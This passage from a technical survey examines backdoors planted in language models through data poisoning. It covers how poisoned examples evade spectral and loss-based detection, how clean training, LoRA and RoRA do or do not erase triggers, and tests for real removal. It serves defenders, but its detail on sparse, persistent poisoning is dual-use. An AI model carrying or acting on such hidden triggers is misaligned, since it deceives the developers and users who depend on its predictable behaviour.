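and the trainer removes the examples with the highest scores. If the model has learned the trigger, poisoned examples should have something in common that clean ones lack. The method works when this common feature is what determines *u*.

Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures on two of their poisoned datasets of program code, one with 8 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 20 among 300,000. Both had produced working backdoors. CodeT5+ reached an ASR above 90% with all three kinds of trigger in the smaller dataset, and CodeT5 reached 82.9% with the identical trigger in the larger one. The method flagged 12 examples in the smaller dataset and 30 in the larger, one and a half times the number poisoned, but none of the flagged examples was poisoned. Earlier studies had reported precision above 90% when 1% of examples were poisoned.

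A rough calculation shows why sparse poison is so hard to find this way. If a fraction ε of the examples is shifted by a distance *d* in one direction, the shift adds ε × (1 − ε) × *d*² to the variance in that direction. Let σ² be the largest variance that the clean data has in any direction. The poison determines *u* only if its contribution is at least comparable to σ², which requires

*d* / σ > 1 / √(ε × (1 − ε))

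| Poisoned examples | Poison fraction | Required shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 σ |
| 8 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 35 σ |
| 20 in 300,000 | 0.0067% | 122 σ |

An example shifted by 10 σ would be very easy to spot for someone who knew the direction of the shift. But when the poisoned fraction is low, the direction of greatest variation reflects an ordinary difference between programs, such as their length, and the highest scores go to unusual clean examples.

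This calculation also suggests that the method would be more sensitive if applied to one source at a time. If all 8 poisoned examples come from a repository that contributes 100 examples, the poison fraction within that repository is 8%, and the required shift falls from 35 σ to 3.7 σ. Grouping won't help if the poison is spread thinly over many sources, or if a whole source is poisoned and there is nothing to compare it with.

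Wang and colleagues' test may also make the method look slightly worse than it is. The flagged lists were very short, so a trainer willing to read a few hundred examples might have found some of the poison. The activations came from CodeBERT, not from the three models whose ASR they measured. If CodeBERT hadn't learned the trigger well, its activations would have contained little sign of the poison. On the other hand, they set the number of examples to flag using the true poison fraction, which a real trainer wouldn't know. They add that the computing time grows with the square of the number of examples, which made the method impractical for the larger dataset.

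A related method, activation clustering, groups examples with similar activations and looks for a suspicious group. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result on code summaries, where activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples when 0.5% of examples were poisoned.

Results on images vary too. When Alex and colleagues deleted the 15% of images with the highest spectral scores, the average ASR of their simultaneous attacks fell from 81.1% to 46.4% on CIFAR10, but only from 89.2% to 80.8% on traffic signs.

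### Using these signals on text

Most of the evidence on how loss changes during training comes from image classifiers, where each example has one label and training lasts many epochs. Fine-tuning a language model differs in ways that affect how a trainer should record the loss.

The loss on a long response is an average over its tokens, which can hide a short target output. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and the poison is one added sentence of 20 tokens. If the loss is 6 on each of those tokens and 1 on the others, the average is 1.2, which is unlikely to stand out. The highest average over any 20 consecutive tokens would be 6. Trainers could save the loss on every token, or at least the highest average over a short stretch. Unusual names and quotations would also score highly, so reviewers would have more examples to read.

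Many language models train for only one epoch, so the log contains a single loss for each example, recorded just before the model learned from it. These losses come from different stages of training. To compare how the loss on each example changes during training, the trainer has to compute the loss on the whole dataset at several saved checkpoints. Each pass takes roughly a third of the compute of a training epoch because it doesn't compute gradients. For a very large dataset, the trainer could limit these passes to the least trusted sources and a random sample of the rest.

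It is also hard to predict whether poisoned text will have a high or low loss. In the film-review experiments described earlier, BERT learned the poisoned labels faster than the clean ones, while RoBERTa learned the main task before the trigger. The result probably depends on how much the model already knows about the task, how obvious the trigger is and how many poisoned examples there are.

Some poisoned text may never have an unusual loss. For instance, each of the poisoned number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment probably had about the same loss as a clean one. Clarke and colleagues did find the link between Michael and German in the student's activations, but they already knew the name and the language, which a trainer would have to guess.

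### What each signal can establish

The studies used very different amounts of poison and flagged very different shares of the data, so their detection rates are hard to compare directly. Part of this table follows from the published counts by simple arithmetic:

| Signal and study | Poison fraction | Share of data flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss at epoch 20, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 10% | 1% | 26% | 2.6% |
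| The same with the loss threshold | 10% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| High loss at epoch 2, Wan and colleagues | about 2% | 6.3% | about 16% | 50% |
| Unusual loss path, Alex and colleagues (CIFAR10) | about 8% | 40% | at most 20% | not measured |
| Spectral signature, Wang and colleagues | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0% | 0% |

Only the last row reports a result at a poison fraction below 1%, and that result is a complete failure. A language model can learn a trigger from far less than 1%, but the table gives little reason to expect any of these methods to catch ten poisoned examples in 10,000.

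The signals also establish different things:

- The average loss shows whether the run learned its main task. It can't rule out a backdoor.
- The loss on an example at one checkpoint shows how surprising the example was at that moment. A high loss can mean poison, a labelling mistake or a difficult example, and a low loss can mean poison or an easy or repeated example.
- A loss path shows whether the model learned an example unusually fast or slowly compared with examples known to be clean. It is only as good as those clean examples, which should cover the rare kinds of data too.
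- Gradients show how strongly an example pulls on the weights, and whether a group of examples pulls in the same direction.
- Internal representations can reveal a group of examples that the model processes differently, if the group is large enough or different enough.

None of these signals proves that a model has a backdoor. To test for one, a trainer can read the flagged examples and look for something they share, such as a name, a phrase or a source. The trainer can then add this feature to ordinary test prompts and compare the model's answers with and without it. The trainer should also run this test on a model trained without the flagged examples. If only the original model responds to the feature with an unexpected output, the flagged examples very likely created a backdoor.

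A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. One way to test the search is to repeat it on a pilot model with a harmless backdoor, such as the switch to German, planted using ten or twenty examples. If the planted examples don't stand out, the first search couldn't have detected a similar attack. Even if they do, a real attack could still be less conspicuous.

A pilot run should use the same settings as the real run. Tools that inspect finished models require similar care. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors tuned to one training intensity (how hard a run fits its poisoned data) often lose accuracy at others.

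## Whether later clean training removes the trigger

Most models go through more training after the poisoned stage. Later training on clean data often weakens the backdoor. The size of this effect depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and, most of all, whether the clean data involves the trigger or the target output.

### How quickly the ASR falls

After teaching Pythia the German switch, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR started at almost 100% and declined slowly, at a different rate for each of the three ways they had distributed the poison across batches. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Backdoors with the same ASR can therefore differ in how long they last. Souly and colleagues don't conclude which distribution makes a backdoor last longest, because they tested only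 three.

In a separate run, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches just before the end of pretraining, then on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same number of points. If the ASR fell ten points between steps 100 and 200, for example, it would take until step 400 to fall another ten. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered somewhat, recovered much faster, so clean training at first made the backdoor more precise and harder to notice.

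Fine-tuning on enough clean data had a larger effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the ASR was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned ones they used.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied image classifiers that their owners keep updating. They poisoned 10% of the original training images, which gave an ASR of at least 99%, and then fine-tuned the classifier repeatedly on clean images that changed a little each time, such as digits rotated by another four degrees. The ASR of all three attacks they tested fell gradually, while clean accuracy held steady. Well-chosen learning rates made the backdoors fade considerably sooner with almost no extra overhead.

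### Why clean examples can miss the trigger

In the toy model of the German backdoor, clean examples have no gradient on the trigger weight *v*, so they leave it unchanged. For image networks, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) likewise explains that clean images don't activate the neurons that detect the trigger, so those neurons' weights have gradients close to zero and hardly change during fine-tuning. The paper proposes deleting the neurons that are inactive on clean images before fine-tuning the rest.

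More clean data doesn't necessarily remove the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that backdoored models fine-tuned on all the available clean samples often stayed in a region of weights where the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's target output, was still low.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, prove that if the clean loss is strongly convex, enough clean fine-tuning always removes a backdoor, and heavier poisoning requires more steps. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so clean training pulls back any weight that the poison has moved. In the toy model, the clean loss is completely flat along *v*, so the proof doesn't apply. Weight decay would pull the weights back along *v*, but very little in a fine-tuning run.

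The decline in Llama therefore probably comes from clean training changing the weights that a real trigger phrase shares with other words. If so, training that changes the model more should erase more of the backdoor. That would fit the mixed results in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022). When users built a new classifier on a poisoned encoder and fine-tuned the whole model, the backdoor disappeared within a few epochs. When users instead adapted an existing model to another task, ordinary fine-tuning didn't always remove the backdoor.

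### Training on the trigger or against the target output

Training on a normal response to a prompt with the trigger changes *v* directly. In the toy model, the gradient from such an example is *p*, the probability of German. While the backdoor is strong, *p* is close to 1, so each example lowers *v* about as much as a poisoned example originally raised it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, compared clean training data with and without the trigger. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models, and each backdoor had its own three-word trigger. The target outputs included a switch to French, a switch to capitals and a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. Twenty steps on this data suppressed the backdoor, which at a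 batch size of 1,024 took only about 200 texts containing the trigger. Twenty steps on web text without any trigger left the ASRs unchanged. This control run was much shorter than Souly and colleagues' clean pretraining, so it doesn't conflict with the slow decline they saw.

Examples can also oppose the target output without containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues poisoned two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one with 90 and the other with 180 examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. This imitates safety training, with German standing in for harmful behaviour. The ASR fell sharply after 50 to 100 of these examples and was below 30% from 100 onwards, but it didn't reach zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 general instructions.

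The trigger may still have some effect after this kind of training. In the toy model, the new examples lower the base weight *b*, which affects every input, but leave *v* unchanged. An ASR of 99% means that *b* + *v* is about 4.6, and an ASR of 30% means that it is about −0.8, so lowering *b* by 5.4 would produce this drop without any change in *v*. If the trainer later taught the model to answer German speakers in German again, *b* would rise and the backdoor could return. This is only a prediction from the toy model, and Souly and colleagues didn't test it. They caution that in earlier work, backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive safety training.

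A trainer can train against the target output without knowing the trigger, but needs at least a good guess about what the backdoor does. Trainers usually don't know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

Removing one backdoor sometimes removes others. When Bouger and colleagues removed the German switch from Llama-3.1-8B, the switch to French also stopped working. Removing the backdoors that changed capitalisation had the same effect. They suggest that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes to the model's activations. The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, their ASR averaged close to 100% after any other type was removed.

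This suggests a defence in which the trainer plants a known backdoor and then removes it, hoping that any unknown one goes too. Huang and colleagues tested the idea on their Qwen3-8B agents. They planted a first backdoor, fine-tuned the agent to learn a second one with a different trigger and action, and checked what had happened to the first. In the 100 pairs where the second backdoor formed, the results were:

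| First backdoor after learning the second | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Agent still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Still active | 15 |
| Partly active | 10 |

In 8 of the 19 pairs in the second row, the first trigger now led to the second backdoor's action at least half the time. Someone who checked only for the original action would have counted these backdoors as removed. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the first backdoor never stayed fully active.

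Huang and colleagues then removed the second backdoor by training on examples that paired its trigger with a normal response. In one version, the agent did the user's task. The first backdoor's ASR was then below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, even though backdoors that had survived the previous step were overrepresented in these runs. In the other version, the agent learned to point out the trigger and decline the unauthorised action, and the ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The agents in this version still recognised the second trigger every time. Traces of the first trigger also remained in the activations of an agent that no longer acted on it.

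Backdoors were harder to erase when an agent had several. When two to four were planted together, learning another backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original ones (36%). But removing one of the original backdoors directly, by training on its trigger, also disabled 52 of the 60 others.

Some of the 56 erasures might have happened without a second backdoor, since two more epochs of any fine-tuning can cause forgetting. Running the same training on normal examples alone would show how many. Huang and colleagues used only one removal schedule and one learning rate, so the results don't show whether a higher rate would have removed the remaining backdoors.

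Whether a backdoor survived also depended on which model wrote the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five of the backdoors that had survived best, with ASRs of 54% to 77% after training on the second backdoor, and planted them again using examples written by another model. The new versions also started with an ASR of 100%, but learning the second backdoor erased four of the five. The sample is small, but like the Pythia runs it suggests that the initial ASR is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

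### Why LoRA forgets poorly

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* measured how much of a backdoor remains after fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the poisoned weights frozen. The experiment planted backdoors in three pretrained models, then fine-tuned them on clean data for a related task. It compared ordinary LoRA with full fine-tuning and with RoRA, a regularized version of LoRA. With a rare word as the trigger, the ASRs after clean fine-tuning included:

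| Model and clean data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, product reviews | 100% | 99.6% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA, grammar judgements | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Full fine-tuning usually removed backdoors better than LoRA, but it wasn't reliable. On the grammar data, the ASR after full fine-tuning was still at least 98% for every model and trigger. In the five cases above, clean accuracy with RoRA ranged from 2.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher than with LoRA.

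Researchers have often blamed LoRA's low rank for this. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, the main problem is that the change LoRA makes is too weak and points in the wrong directions. If the adapted weights are W₀ + *s* × ΔW, the analysis finds that a simple linear classifier gives the correct label despite the trigger once

*s* > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ₀ / σ_Δ

Here σ₀ and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W₀ and ΔW, which measure how much each matrix can amplify an input. The other three quantities are shares of the largest possible effect:

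- ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights favour the target label when the trigger is present.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the LoRA change favours the correct label on clean inputs.
- ρ_tr is how much the trigger can weaken that support.

If σ₀ is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.4 and ρ_tr is 0.15, then *s* must exceed 40. By comparison, Huang and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in their LoRA runs. The formula is slightly too optimistic, because the paper assumes only a minimum value for the backdoor's strength. A guarantee that covers every backdoor above that minimum needs ρ_bd = 1, which raises the threshold in this example to 80.

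RoRA changes all the quantities that the trainer can influence:

1. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the pretrained weights' contribution. The adapter then has to learn more of the task itself, which raises ρ_cl.
2. It penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the pretrained weights, which lowers ρ_tr.
3. After training, it scales up the adapter in each layer until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

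Scaling up an ordinary LoRA adapter also lowered the ASR eventually, but clean accuracy fell too at very large multipliers. Most of RoRA's reduction in ASR came from the first change. For LLaMA on film reviews with the rare word, that change alone cut the ASR from 100% to 23.0%, while the overlap penalty alone cut it only to 77.5%. The result depends on how much is switched off, though. With 5% switched off instead of 10%, LLaMA's ASR was 54.1% even with the other two changes. RoRA was also less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence and the clean data was grammar judgements, leaving an ASR of 60.1% for BERT and 74.9% for RoBERTa.

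RoRA makes the clean task outweigh the trigger but doesn't change the poisoned pretrained weights, so the backdoor would return if someone removed the adapter or replaced it with an ordinary one.

### An ASR that rises after clean training

A low ASR can also mean that the model can't yet perform the behaviour in the test. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained them into agents using only clean data. They measured the ASR after every stage, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 responses contained the target output. In one setting with the largest model, three seeds gave these results:

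| Measured after | Mean ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.1% | 5.6% to 22.5% |
| Preference training | 13.8% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

The test prompts were in a chat format that the models learned only during supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say ASR was low after pretraining because the models couldn't yet respond properly to these prompts, even though they had already learned the association. Models given the same clean training but no poison never produced the target output, so the later data didn't create the backdoor.

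With another kind of trigger, the ASR after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three seeds, but all three models ended at 87.9% or more. A trainer who tested the model with the 1.3% ASR after pretraining could have dismissed a backdoor that later worked on most prompts. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing gibberish and language switching as the backdoor behaviors, which a model can produce during pretraining.

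The measured strength of the backdoor also depends on how many responses are sampled per prompt. In the setting in the table, only 1.8% of individual responses contained the target output at the end of training, so a test with one response per prompt would have made the backdoor look much weaker.

### Before calling a backdoor removed

Someone who knows the trigger can try to teach a model the backdoor again to test whether it was removed or only suppressed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) did this with very few poisoned examples. Models that had a low ASR after common removal methods returned to a high ASR within a few epochs. After the same retraining, ASR stayed low in models that had never had the backdoor and in models whose removal training had included triggered inputs with correct labels. The test needs a never-poisoned model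 for comparison because enough poisoned examples would teach the trigger to any model.

Several other checks follow from the experiments above:

- Measure the ASR after every later stage of training, in the prompt format that people will actually use.
- Take enough samples. If 2% of responses to the trigger contain the target output, 50 responses will miss the backdoor 36% of the time.
- Compare all the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, since the trigger may now produce a different unwanted output.
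- Repeat the removal run without the trigger in the data. This shows whether the removal examples did the work or the model was forgetting anyway.
- Fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary data for its next use, and measure the ASR again. If the removal relied on an adapter, test the base model without it as well.

A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can only test the removal method, for example by planting a harmless backdoor at the stage where the suspect data entered and then applying the planned clean training. If the planted backdoor survives, that training is not enough. Even if it disappears, the unknown one may have survived, as the fixed sentences did in Bouger and colleagues' models. When the trainer knows the suspect source and can afford to retrain, going back to a checkpoint from before that data and retraining without it is more dependable than trying to remove the backdoor.
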